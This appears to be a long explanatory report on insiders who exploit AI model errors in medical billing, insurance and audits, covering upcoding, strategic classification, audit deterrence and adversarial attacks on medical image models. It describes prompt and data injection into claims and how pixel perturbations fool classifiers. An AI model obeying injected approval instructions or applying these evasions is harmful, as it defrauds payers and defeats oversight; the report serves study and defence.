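# Insiders who profit from an AI model's errors: upcoding, insurance claims and audits

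## Insiders, their incentives and the ways they can mislead a model

Organisations that pay claims or grant approvals use AI models for part of the checking. A health insurer passes incoming bills through a fraud detector. A motor insurer may run photographs of a dented door through an image model, and an auditor may search a company's ledgers with software that flags odd entries. The people who supply these bills, photographs and ledgers are entitled to do so, and they stand to gain or lose money depending on the result.

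An insider here is a person or organisation with rightful access to a model or its inputs who gains when the model errs in their favour. The term is older and broader in computer security. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, counts anyone with "authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources" and lists harms from espionage to workplace violence. A surgeon who bills an insurer is not on the insurer's staff and would hardly figure in that guidance, yet she writes the text given to the insurer's model. Some security specialists now apply the term to AI as well. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth of the security firm SailPoint counts AI agents working inside a company as insiders. This section uses the term only for people and organisations that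 mislead a model.

Unlike an outside hacker, an insider does not have to break in. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that people who submit data to a running model can sway its output without gaining access to the model or the computers that host it. Passwords and access logs are therefore little help against them. An insider wants a particular decision from the model and may have no interest in the records a data thief would steal.

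An honest mistake, such as a clerk typing the wrong code, is hard to tell from manipulation because the two differ in intent, which a claim form does not show. Some honest mistakes should cost the practice money and others should earn it money, so a long run of errors in the practice's favour is suspicious. It is not proof, because a practice that looks for its underpayments but never for its overpayments will produce the same pattern without anyone lying.

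### Billers, claimants and auditees

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues describe a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. To prevent similar cases, they suggest, an insurer could require an image model to confirm from a photograph that each mole needs surgery, but the doctor seeking payment would also supply the photograph.

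Claimants ask for a benefit based on information they submit themselves. *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), describes patients who supply their own health data, a practice that has grown with telemedicine. Patients have a reason to send data that make their case look more urgent if they want an earlier operation, or less so if they fear the stigma of a diagnosis.

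An auditee is a person or organisation whose records, products or conduct someone else is checking. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, gives the example of a drug company running a clinical trial. If a regulator let an algorithm measure a drug's effect from images of each patient before and after treatment, the company would handle both sets of images and could tamper with the later set.

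In all these cases the insider faces a judging model, which decides on, scores or flags what the insider submits. Insiders may also use a drafting model to write the submission. Examples include an AI scribe, which listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, and a tool that reads the note and proposes billing codes. An insider can profit from a drafting model's errors without attacking it. If a scribe tends to write up mild complaints as serious ones, the practice earns more by leaving the draft uncorrected. One bill may pass through a drafting model at the clinic and then a judging model at the insurer.

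### One claim, from the visit to the payment

When a woman with diabetes sees her usual doctor in the United States, the doctor writes a note on the visit or corrects one that an AI scribe has drafted. The doctor or a billing specialist then uses the note to choose diagnosis codes, which record what is wrong with her, and a visit-level code, which records how demanding the visit was. The fee depends on the visit-level code.

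For a returning patient, three of these codes are 99212, 99213 and 99214, in rising order. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Under the rules in its billing booklet, *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026), the doctor chooses most visit levels by either time spent or the complexity of the medical decision making. Training slides by Busby (2026) divide complexity into the problems addressed, the data reviewed, and the risk to the patient from how the doctor manages the case. Two of these three components must reach a level before the doctor may bill it. One minor problem with minimal risk and little or no data fits 99212. A single stable chronic illness fits 99213, and 99214 requires decision making of moderate complexity.

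Describing the diabetes as "stable" can therefore reduce what the doctor is paid. The problem component stays at the low level if the note calls the disease stable, but it can rise if the note says the disease is getting worse, and together with one of the other two components it then raises the visit to 99214. A doctor could defend either description for a patient whose blood sugar has risen slightly since the spring. But CMS requires the record to support the level billed, does not count the volume of documentation, and considers a higher level improper where a lower one fits better.

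The claim then goes to the payer. Payers typically use automated fraud detectors, which Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues described in 2019 as increasingly powered by machine learning. A Medicare contractor may also ask for the note to confirm that the visit was necessary and the code correct. If nothing stops the claim, the payer sends the money. Nobody examines the patient again during this process, and the reviewer compares the claim with a note produced by the same practice.

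A hospital stay follows a different formula. CMS's *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* explains that the hospital receives an amount per discharge that reflects the average resources used nationally for similar patients, whatever this particular patient cost. To find the similar patients, Medicare assigns each stay to a diagnosis-related group, or DRG. The details are in MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), as revised in November 2025; MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The hospital reports a principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures. These place the stay in one of 346 base groups, and most of those split again according to whether the patient had a complication or accompanying illness, or a major one. That made 772 groups for fiscal year 2026. HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison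 to FY 2026 Rates*, from an association of healthcare finance managers, gives 768 from October 2026. Each group carries a weight, and leaving aside local wages and various add-ons, the arithmetic is

payment = base rate × DRG weight.

The operating base rate for 2026 was $6,753. If the plain version of a group had a weight of 1.0 and the version with a major complication had a weight of 1.5 (both weights are invented), a single secondary diagnosis could raise the payment by about $3,380.

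A single word in the record may again decide whether a diagnosis reaches the claim. Under the official coding guidelines, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC (2026)) hosts, a provider's statement that a patient has a condition is sufficient for the code, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. A coder can code "sepsis" but must ask the doctor what "urosepsis" means, because the guidelines treat that term as nonspecific and give it no default code. Wording also affects the code for severe sepsis. Kidney failure counts towards it if it is associated with the sepsis, but not if the record attributes it to another illness. The coder's question to the doctor is proper and often compulsory, but it also gives a hospital with an interest in the answer an opportunity to pressure the doctor.

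Now suppose the woman has left traditional Medicare for a private plan, as 55 percent of eligible people had by 2025, according to MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024). Medicare pays her plan a monthly base rate multiplied by a risk score, which depends on her age, sex, diagnoses and a few other facts. MedPAC (2026) defines a score of 1.0 as national average spending. If the base rate is $1,000 a month, a rise in her score from 1.0 to 1.2 brings the plan another $200 a month, whether or not she needs more care. This system, called risk adjustment, has a sound purpose, because without it plans would lose money on sick people and avoid them. But it also gives the insurer opposite interests in the same record, since the insurer checks the doctor's bill for padding and gains when the doctor writes down more diagnoses.

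Upcoding means billing for a costlier service or a sicker patient than the facts support, while coding intensity means how much severity the record shows for a patient or visit, justified or not. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) attributes the high coding intensity of private plans partly to fuller documentation and partly to fraudulent data, and describes the two as often impossible to separate. High coding intensity costs Medicare the same whatever its cause. MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend 14 percent, or $76 billion, more on private-plan members, though part of that comes from plans attracting people who cost less than their scores predict.

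### The means, from crude to subtle

The crudest method is to invent the facts. In phantom billing, a provider charges for services or supplies that the patient never received, which is clearly fraud. This may work even if the model judging the claim has no technical flaw, because the false claim is well-formed.

Exaggeration means overstating something that did happen. Upcoding is one example, and the *Science* article mentions another, the habit some physicians have of overstating anaesthesia times. Exaggerating knowingly is also fraud, but it is harder to prove because severity and complexity are matters of judgement, and a borderline case can reasonably be judged either way.

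The dispute begins when a biller chooses among true facts. Every note and bill leaves something out, so a biller who has learned which combinations pay can select them using only true statements. In a 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues predicted that attackers would look for codes or words that are "individually truthful but in combination yield anomalously high reimbursement". An investigator could check such a claim line by line and find nothing false.

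Rewording means stating the same facts in different words. The *Science* article gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores patients for the risk of opioid abuse. The model gives a high score to a note with "back pain" and "chronic alcohol abuse", but a low score if the note says "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol dependence" instead. The article presents this change as needing no overt misrepresentation. That is fair for "lumbago", which is another name for pain in the lower back, but less fair for the second swap, since US diagnosis codes treat abuse and dependence as different conditions. A reviewer has to know medicine to tell harmless synonyms from altered diagnoses, and both can appear in the same sentence.

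An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misjudges it. For example, an attacker can compute changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small for a person to see but turn the model's "benign" into "malignant". Finlayson and colleagues, who succeeded in fooling medical image models this way in their own trials, regard using the technique on a diagnostic model as overt fraud. They are less sure about rotating a picture to an angle that fools the model, because a dermatologist may in principle hold the camera at any angle.

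The last method is to address the model directly. Language models can mistake text inside a document for an order. In prompt injection, the insider exploits this by adding an instruction to the submission, such as one to approve the claim. In data injection, the hidden text adds false or padded facts for the model to count, without giving an instruction. Hidden false facts are a form of invention, and fraud by the ordinary test. A hidden instruction fits that test less easily because it asserts nothing untrue about the patient or the car, but hiding it is still strong evidence of the writer's intent.

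The subtlety of these manipulations does not indicate how dishonest they are. Invisible pixel changes take skill and are plainly dishonest, but a respectable professional body once recommended leaving a true code off a bill, which takes no skill.

### Upcoding as an attack that already exists

According to the *Science* article, the website of the Endocrine Society, which represents hormone specialists, advised providers not to bill the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It advised them to bill instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. In the article's illustration, an insurer denies a claim that lists metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity. The insurer approves a second version that replaces metabolic syndrome with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and raised blood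 fats.

Every code in the second version is true. It differs from the first by leaving out another true code that would have led to a refusal. Finlayson and colleagues call this a moral grey zone and acknowledge that the advice arguably served patients seeking cover as well as doctors seeking payment. Under today's outpatient coding guidelines, all documented coexisting conditions should be coded, which weakens the case for leaving one out. But an insurer can learn most of what the missing label would have shown from the component diseases.

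The papers' main argument, that medical billing resembles an adversarial attack, builds on cases like this. A person who makes an adversarial example controls an input, has some idea how the system will respond, and shapes the input to get the desired response. Providers have long shaped billing codes in the same way to get a payer's approval. The 2018 preprint said cautiously that upcoding could "arguably" count as an adversarial attack on reimbursement algorithms. The 2019 article conceded that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge attack in healthcare. But the motive already existed in a country's billing system and in a fraud business that the article put at $250 billion, and the article predicted that the techniques would follow as insurers tightened their checks.

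Fraud involving photographs of moles might escalate in steps. If an insurer starts to demand a picture before it pays for a mole removal, a fraudster could send pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer then verifies that each picture comes from the right patient, the fraudster could keep the genuine picture and change its pixels to mislead the AI model that assesses it. Software could also search automatically for the combinations of billing codes that pay most or that a payer is least likely to reject.

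The comparison between upcoding and adversarial attacks is convincing about motive and the submitter's position, but less so about mechanism. An upcoded bill normally contains a falsehood, and even a flawless payment rule would pay it, whereas an adversarial photograph shows the real mole and the model misclassifies it. The metabolic-syndrome case is a closer match because the payer gives different answers to two accurate descriptions of the same patient. A strong motive also does not mean that people will adopt a hard method while an easy one still works. A biller who can choose a higher code without being caught has no need to add noise to an image. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect some manipulation, but much weaker reason to expect sophisticated methods.

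Some insiders have motives that have little to do with greed. In a hypothetical example from the article, insurers use risk scores to refuse opioid prescriptions, and a physician is certain that her patient desperately needs oxycontin but knows the model's score will lead to a refusal. She could type in a pattern of codes or phrases, selected by an algorithm, that guarantees approval. If she is right about the patient, she is working around an error the model had already made, but if she is wrong, she has disabled a check meant to catch mistakes like hers. The model cannot distinguish these cases from the text, and she may not be able to either.

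Insurers can also profit from a model's errors. The 2018 preprint gives a hypothetical example in which a government guideline requires insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes. An insurer that could not change the guideline could still alter the mildly positive images so that the model missed the disease and fewer patients qualified. Chang and colleagues think that outside organisations such as insurers may have the largest financial incentive of anyone to manipulate healthcare AI, but that they usually have limited access to the models and would more likely work with a partner. The risk-score arrangement described above gives insurers a simpler way to profit, through diagnoses they already collect.

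Finlayson and colleagues end by discussing whether to act early or wait. They base the case for waiting on the history of the internet, whose designers kept the network simple and left many problems for users to solve as they arose, an approach called the "procrastination principle". Early action on medical AI might prevent harm, but it might also write a mistaken idea of the threat into regulation and hold back useful tools. They doubt that vulnerable models should be kept out of use until they are robust, because adequate robustness was not close and patients stood to benefit in the meantime. They prefer small steps, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured. Their own earlier paper contains one of the better arguments against waiting long. As recently as 2013, most hospitals were still using a diagnosis-coding scheme published in 1978, and a weakness in software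 that changes this slowly can remain for years after it becomes widely known.

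## What game theory predicts when people adapt to a model

A payer that expects billers to adapt to its model can plan for this when it designs the model. Strategic classification, the theory of how to do so, studies classifiers whose subjects can spend effort or money to change what the classifier measures and so get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the basic model and opened with the example of a school that selects its pupils. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so the number of books at home ought to help the school choose. But books are cheap, and parents who hear of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. Unlike a biller who upcodes, these parents break no rule, but the mathematics is the same for both because it includes only what a person shows, the effort or money needed to show it, and the benefit of doing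 so.

### The rule and the reply

The game has two moves. The designer publishes a rule f that accepts or refuses any set of features. A person with true features x then picks the features x′ to show, so as to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and c(x, x′) is the cost of getting from x to x′. (Hardt and colleagues score a refusal as −1, so acceptance is worth 2 in their version.) Anyone who already qualifies under the rule stays put. Anyone else looks for the cheapest x′ that would qualify and moves there if it costs less than acceptance is worth. The designer wants the decisions to be right about x, but the rule can only use x′.

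The designer moves first because people can only respond to a rule that exists, and the rule then stays in force while thousands of people study it. CMS, for example, publishes its criteria for visit levels, and doctors then bill under them. The designer can work out in advance how people will respond and pick the rule that works best once they have adapted to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Some earlier researchers had modelled the contest as zero-sum, with one side's gain always the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues point out that few real cases fit this description. When a good student enters a good school, for example, both benefit.

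Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that people with a true score of 0.7 or more deserve acceptance. Acceptance is worth 1 and manipulating a score upward costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise a score by more than 0.2. If the designer sets the bar at 0.7, everyone with a true score of 0.5 or more gets in (a person at exactly 0.5 only breaks even). Moving the bar to 0.9 limits acceptance to those who deserve it. Reaching the bar would cost someone at 0.65 more than acceptance is worth (1.25), but someone at 0.75 can reach it for 0.75. However, people with true scores between 0.7 and 0.9 must now manipulate their scores to get in, although they already deserve acceptance.

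How far this remedy generalises depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues prove their main theorem for costs that they call separable, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, every profile has a price, and moving to a more expensive one costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 100 books minus the price of 50, while going down is free. Anyone who can afford one profile can afford any other at the same price, so the designer gains nothing by accepting one and refusing the other. The best rule therefore accepts every profile above a certain price, and the designer only has to find that price. An algorithm can do this in reasonable time from a sample of correctly labelled cases, and can get as close as the designer wants to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against people who game it.

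That is a strong result, but the resulting rule ranks people by how hard their profile is to produce, which may have little to do with how well the profile predicts the outcome. A diagnosis that predicts future medical spending well but takes one click to add would count for almost nothing. The theorem also requires a separable cost function. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

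### What robust rules cost honest people

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define "social burden" as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to bear to get in. If true scores in the example are spread evenly, the burden is zero with the bar at 0.7. It rises to one third with the bar at 0.9, because two thirds of the deserving then face an average cost of 0.5. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a designer who gains accuracy by raising the bar in this way always raises the burden too.

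They recommend looking at the bars in between. With a bar of 0.8, the designer still wrongly accepts people from 0.6 to 0.7, half as many as before, but the burden is a quarter of the burden at full accuracy. A payer has little reason to stop there on its own, because other people bear the burden. In medical billing, the burden would probably be the time honest practices spend writing longer notes for visits that already met the standard.

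All this assumes that everyone faces the same costs. A hospital chain with coding software and consultants can presumably reshape a record more cheaply than a doctor working alone. Suppose group A pays 5 per unit as before and group B pays 10, so B's members can afford a rise of only 0.1. A bar at 0.9 wrongly excludes members of B whose true scores are between 0.7 and 0.8, a bar at 0.8 wrongly admits members of A whose true scores are between 0.6 and 0.7, and any bar in between produces some of both errors. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves in a more general model that the designer's best rule errs by admitting some unqualified members of the advantaged group and excluding some qualified members of the disadvantaged one. If the designer must use one rule for both groups, the near-perfect accuracy that Hardt and colleagues promised disappears,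 even with separable costs.

Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing one group leaves both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the designer cares most about not refusing qualified people and has therefore set the bar at 0.8. The designer then pays half of group B's costs, so both groups pay 5 per unit, and can now raise the bar to 0.9 without refusing anyone qualified. Only the designer gains from this change. A member of B with a true score of 0.8 used to get in without paying and now pays 0.5, while one at 0.75 used to pay 0.5 and now pays 0.75. Members of group A either pay more than before or lose their places, unless they were already above 0.9.

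### What an audit adds

Raising the bar works only until it reaches the top of the scale. If software halves the cost of a higher score to 2.5 per unit, people can gain from raising their scores by up to 0.4, and the designer would need a bar of 1.1 on a scale that stops at 1. The best available bar, 1.0, lets in everyone above 0.6. Billing has the same limit, since a payer cannot prevent exaggeration by requiring patients to be sicker than its sickest category. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, prove that when a feature is informative, bounded and can be faked at low cost, a designer who can only set a rule may get no value from it; a perfect check would recover all of that value.

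The arithmetic of checking is short. Let g be the gain from a false claim, p the probability of an audit, and F a penalty on top of repaying g. If an audit always finds the falsehood, the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − p)g − pF,

which is positive when p is below g/(g + F). For an upcoded visit that brings in an extra $60, with a penalty of $180, the break-even is 60/240, or 25%.

A payer might use a fraud score to direct its audits, checking 50% of the claims the score flags and 2% of the rest. An upcoded claim would then have an expected payoff of −$60 if flagged and $55.20 if altered so that the score passes it. A biller who cannot fool the score does best to bill honestly and earn nothing extra, so a way of fooling it is worth $55.20 per claim. A tool that cost $50,000 would pay for itself after 906 claims. The tool would not help against random audits, because nothing in a claim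 would change its odds of being checked. But if the payer randomly checked only 2% of all claims, plain upcoding would earn the same expected $55.20 without the tool. The section on deployment covers random audits in practice.

The penalty matters as much as the audit rate. If a payer that finds an upcoded claim only takes its money back, F is zero, the break-even audit rate is 100%, and cheating is profitable unless the payer audits every claim. Audits also miss some false claims, especially when the auditor can only compare a claim with a note from the same practice. If audits catch half of the false claims they examine, the payer has to audit 50% of claims to get the same effect as auditing 25% and catching every false one.

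In September 2026, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti added audits to strategic classification. In their model, a person stops faking a feature when the chance of detection, multiplied by the gap between getting away with it and getting caught, reaches the "gaming rent", which is the amount saved by faking the feature instead of taking the honest alternative. With the figures above, that is 25% × $240 = $60. They conclude that a payer with a limited number of audits should add them where a small increase would tip the most valuable group of cheats into honesty, which is not necessarily where the largest frauds are possible. If some people have little to lose from getting caught, deterring the last of them can cost more than it saves. The best policy then tolerates some cheating, so a payer that still finds fraud has not necessarily audited too little.

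Too many audits can also do harm. Suppose one in ten audits of honest claims wrongly finds the claim false. At an audit rate of 25%, these errors cost an honest biller an average of $6 per claim. Raising the rate to 50% doubles that loss to $12 and deters nobody else, because the cheats had already stopped at 25%. In the model, if the errors are common enough and the audit rate keeps rising, honest people eventually stop applying.

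A payer could get the same deterrence from fewer audits and a harsher penalty. With the penalty F at $5,940, the break-even audit rate falls to 1%. The honest biller still loses $6 per claim on average, but now one honest claim in 1,000 loses $6,000, instead of one in 40 losing $240. A $6,000 loss may do far more than 25 times the harm of a $240 loss. An insurer that audits doctors does not bear the harm of false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm in this position will choose a harsh penalty and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm will choose milder penalties and more audits.

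The best audit plan can be hard to find. If a cheat can switch between several features and the payer can make only a fixed number of inspections, the problem is NP-hard, because blocking one kind of manipulation achieves nothing while the cheat can still use another. The payer also learns slowly, because it never sees what a deterred cheat would have done. An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), found that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a threshold gets the benefit, but much harder to find when a fixed number of places goes to the highest scorers. Insurance claims mostly resemble the easier case, because paying one claim does not prevent the insurer from paying another.

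### Gaming and real improvement

Someone who falls short of a rule can also respond by improving enough to deserve acceptance. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can shuffle spending between credit cards or take a course in managing money. In the paper's linear model, people work on whichever feature raises their score most for the effort. If that feature reflects real creditworthiness, the bank can leave its rule unadjusted. If it does not, the bank can still judge everyone correctly by raising the bar, but it misses out on good loans to people who would have improved under a different rule.

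Whether people improve or fake can depend on the audit rate alone. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate her assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught leaves her 2 worse off than succeeding. If the lender checks 5% of asset figures, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so she fakes. If the lender checks 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so she earns the credential.

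Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, view strict rules more favorably than Milli and colleagues did. They assume that improvement is harder than manipulation but tends to raise a score further. A firm that foresees manipulation then sets a stricter threshold purely for its own profit, which makes improvement the better choice for more people. The two results are compatible because a stricter threshold can lead unqualified people to improve while also burdening those who were already qualified. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also warn that a firm that imposes equal acceptance rates for fairness, without considering how people will respond, can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. Their numerical tests use data built from real credit-score statistics, but people's responses are simulated from the model.

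This good outcome is less likely in medical billing. Doctors are paid more for complex visits, so a doctor can legitimately qualify for a higher visit level by doing more, but some of that work may not help the patient. Risk adjustment pays health plans more for sicker members, so a plan that made its members healthier would tend to receive less. The payer wants an accurate record, and someone tempted to upcode usually has no real improvement to make instead.

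When people really change the features a model rewards, rather than faking them, its designer can learn which features affect the outcome. In *Gaming Helps!*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university that notices a link between applicants' success and the make of car their parents arrive in. If the university rewards the car, families rent better cars, the link weakens, and the university drops the car when it next refits its formula. School grades would stay in the formula, because students who work for better grades really do better later. But when people fake a feature that matters, the outcome does not change, and the designer may wrongly conclude that the feature is irrelevant. For example, a payer that refits its model on padded records could conclude that a serious disease predicts little cost, because many of the people coded with the disease do not have it.

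### Whether hiding the rule helps

Institutions often justify secrecy by the risk of gaming. If nobody knew what raised a score, nobody would manipulate it, and in the first example a plain cutoff at 0.7 would pick the right people without burdening anyone. But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. They concede that good accuracy may sometimes require secrecy.

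Partial knowledge of a model can lead to worse results than full knowledge or none. Suppose the designer has secretly raised the bar to 0.9 to allow for manipulation, and people think it is still 0.7. Those between 0.5 and 0.7 manipulate their scores to reach 0.7 and are rejected anyway. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 think they already qualify, so they do nothing and are rejected too. Only people at 0.9 or above get in, a third of those who deserve to, because the higher bar works only if qualified people know they have to clear it.

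Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of a hidden rule minus that of a published one, when the designer has built the rule to withstand gaming. They give a condition under which this price is positive, so publishing the rule reduces error. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them with the first proof that this can happen, though the proof does not imply that publishing is always better.

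More recent work supports disclosure in some settings. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a designer who keeps updating a hidden rule. People respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students do when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. In the worst case, the designer makes up to 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a published rule, where γ measures how slowly people forget. At γ = 0.9, that is ten times as many. Under other conditions, the multiplier is the number of different true profiles that people can make look the same. These bounds describe the worst sequence of applicants, and an ordinary sequence may lead to far fewer mistakes.

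*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a list of fairness constraints that a decision rule might obey, without saying which one applies. This is a compromise between publishing the actual constraint, which can invite advantaged people to exploit it, and hiding it, which causes a larger number of qualified people to be refused and leads everyone to put more effort into misdirected manipulation. In the paper's own model, though, people who deal with the system repeatedly soon learn which constraint applies.

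Audit plans raise the same issue. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that concealing audit rates gains the designer nothing in their model, but they assume that people who cannot see the rate do not overestimate it. A payer with a reputation for frequent audits might therefore benefit from concealing a low rate. The break-even formula can help a payer decide whether to disclose its rate. In the example, a payer that audits 30% of claims deters cheating by announcing the rate, while one that audits 2% would reveal that cheating is profitable.

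A designer can also publish a rule that leaves the outcome partly to chance. In the first example, the chance of acceptance could rise evenly from 0 at a score of 0.6 to 1 at 0.8. Raising a score by 0.01 costs 0.05 and adds five percentage points to the chance of acceptance, a gain also worth 0.05, so nobody gains by manipulating. If scores are spread evenly, the lottery misjudges 5% of people, compared with 20% under the plain public bar at 0.7. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) examines whether such rules also reduce the unequal effects of gaming. A lottery would be hard to defend to a patient whose valid claim it had refused, so it may be usable only for deciding whom to check.

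In a law article, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that decision-makers can exaggerate the danger of gaming to justify secrecy that hides bias or careless design. They do not count it as gaming when someone uses knowledge of a rule to avoid an unjustified refusal. The physician in the earlier example would therefore not be gaming the model if she is right about her patient. In their view, a regulator should start with error rates, broken down by type and by group, because a decision-maker can publish these without helping anyone cheat. If the rates showed suspicious patterns, the decision-maker would have to justify itself or disclose more, perhaps only to certain audiences.

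Their examples are loan applicants and job candidates, who face a rule once or twice. A billing company that submits thousands of claims can infer much about a hidden rule from the decisions it receives. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* describes earlier work in which people must learn a rule from the results of others like themselves, and unequal access to those results makes the outcomes unfair. Secrecy may therefore hinder a solo doctor more than the firm that the payer has most reason to fear. On balance, the theory favours publishing what makes a claim valid, because honest billers need to know it. It gives much less support to publishing which claims the payer will check, since that mainly helps dishonest billers.

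### Costs, calculation and scruples

These predictions depend on the designer knowing how much people give up when they manipulate their data. Hardt and colleagues tested what happens when the designer gets this wrong, using 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They made rough estimates of what a spammer would give up by changing each of 15 features. Adding words takes little effort, for instance, while removing a link defeats the purpose of the message. They then built their rule on one set of estimates and let simulated spammers respond according to another. The rule still beat a standard classifier, even when the spammers gamed only a little. But the researchers computed every response themselves, so the test shows that the rule can work despite errors in the estimates but gives little evidence about how real spammers behave.

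Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, relax the assumption further. They show that a designer who has only a finite list of possible manipulation patterns, one of which is the true one, can still learn a good rule with more data, as long as each person has a limited number of moves. That condition is harder to meet when a language model can reword a note in thousands of ways. The model also lowers the cost of each move, so a threshold based on last year's costs may now be too low.

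One person's costs can also depend on what others do. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) call separable costs "somewhat restrictive" and observe that a few students who falsely claim to be top of their class may escape notice, while a large number would prompt a university to investigate. In billing, the risk of detection could instead fall as more practices join in, because if a fraud score compares each practice with its peers and all of them drift towards higher codes together, none stands out.

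The theory also assumes that people calculate perfectly. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to find the exact best response. Shao and colleagues list models of people who respond with errors, adjust step by step or plan several rounds ahead. Planning ahead could make matters worse for the designer. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that people who face the same auditor repeatedly might hold back for a while to mislead it about how much they stand to gain. The assumption of perfect calculation fits a billing company with software and a long record of past decisions better than it fits a patient making one claim. But even the company acts on the audit rate it believes in, so it will bill honestly if it believes the rate is 30% when it is actually 2%.

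The basic model leaves out conscience, but it is easy to add by putting a dollar value on a biller's dislike of cheating. At a 2% audit rate, she upcodes unless that value is more than $55.20. If half of the people between 0.5 and 0.7 in the first example would never manipulate a score, the plain bar at 0.7 admits only half as many unqualified people. The robust bar at 0.9 then rejects all the qualified people between 0.7 and 0.9 whose principles stop them from manipulating a score, while admitting equally qualified people who will manipulate theirs. The standard theory leaves out this harm. Experiments are needed to find out how many people have such scruples, and the section on field experiments describes a study in Kenya that tested the theory on real people.

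## Laboratory attacks on medical imaging models

Strategic classification takes the cost of a manipulation as given. Experiments on image models help to estimate that cost by showing how much of an image an attacker has to change, and how much the attacker has to know, to make a model err. Researchers have run many such experiments. Of the security studies on healthcare AI that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% dealt with adversarial examples. Public collections of medical images make these attacks convenient to study, so the figure doesn't show how often insiders try them.

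### How a small change flips a classifier

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, which record the brightness or colour of each pixel, and calculates a score for each possible diagnosis. An attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model as wrong as possible while keeping every number close to its original value:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

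Here x is the original image, y is the correct diagnosis and θ is the model's internal settings. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to see.

A simplified model shows why this can work. Suppose it multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results. Changing one value by 0.02 moves the total by only 0.00002. But if the attacker changes every value by that amount in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 3, which may be enough to turn "benign" into "malignant". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by less than 0.01. A model can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify an altered one with no visible flaws.

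Real networks are more complicated than this simple sum, but Finlayson and colleagues give the usual explanation that they contain many parts that behave like it. An attacker who knows the model's settings can calculate which way to change each pixel to cause an error. An attacker without that knowledge can do the calculation on a substitute model, because changes that fool one model often fool another.

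### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson and colleagues built three models to attack. One checked photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist, one checked chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, and one checked close-up photographs of moles for melanoma. All three adapted ResNet-50, a widely used network already trained on everyday photographs. Their performance roughly matched that of well-known published systems of the time, although the melanoma model was somewhat weaker.

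The researchers tried two kinds of attack. One spread an invisible change across the whole image, with ε set at 0.02, which is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The other added a visible patch with a computed pattern that works on any image. They ran both as white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the target model's inner workings, and as black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not. For the black-box attacks, they computed the change on a separately trained model and used it against the target.

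As a control, they pasted on patches made from ordinary medical images, choosing those the model most confidently assigned to the diagnosis they wanted. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

| Images given to the model | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
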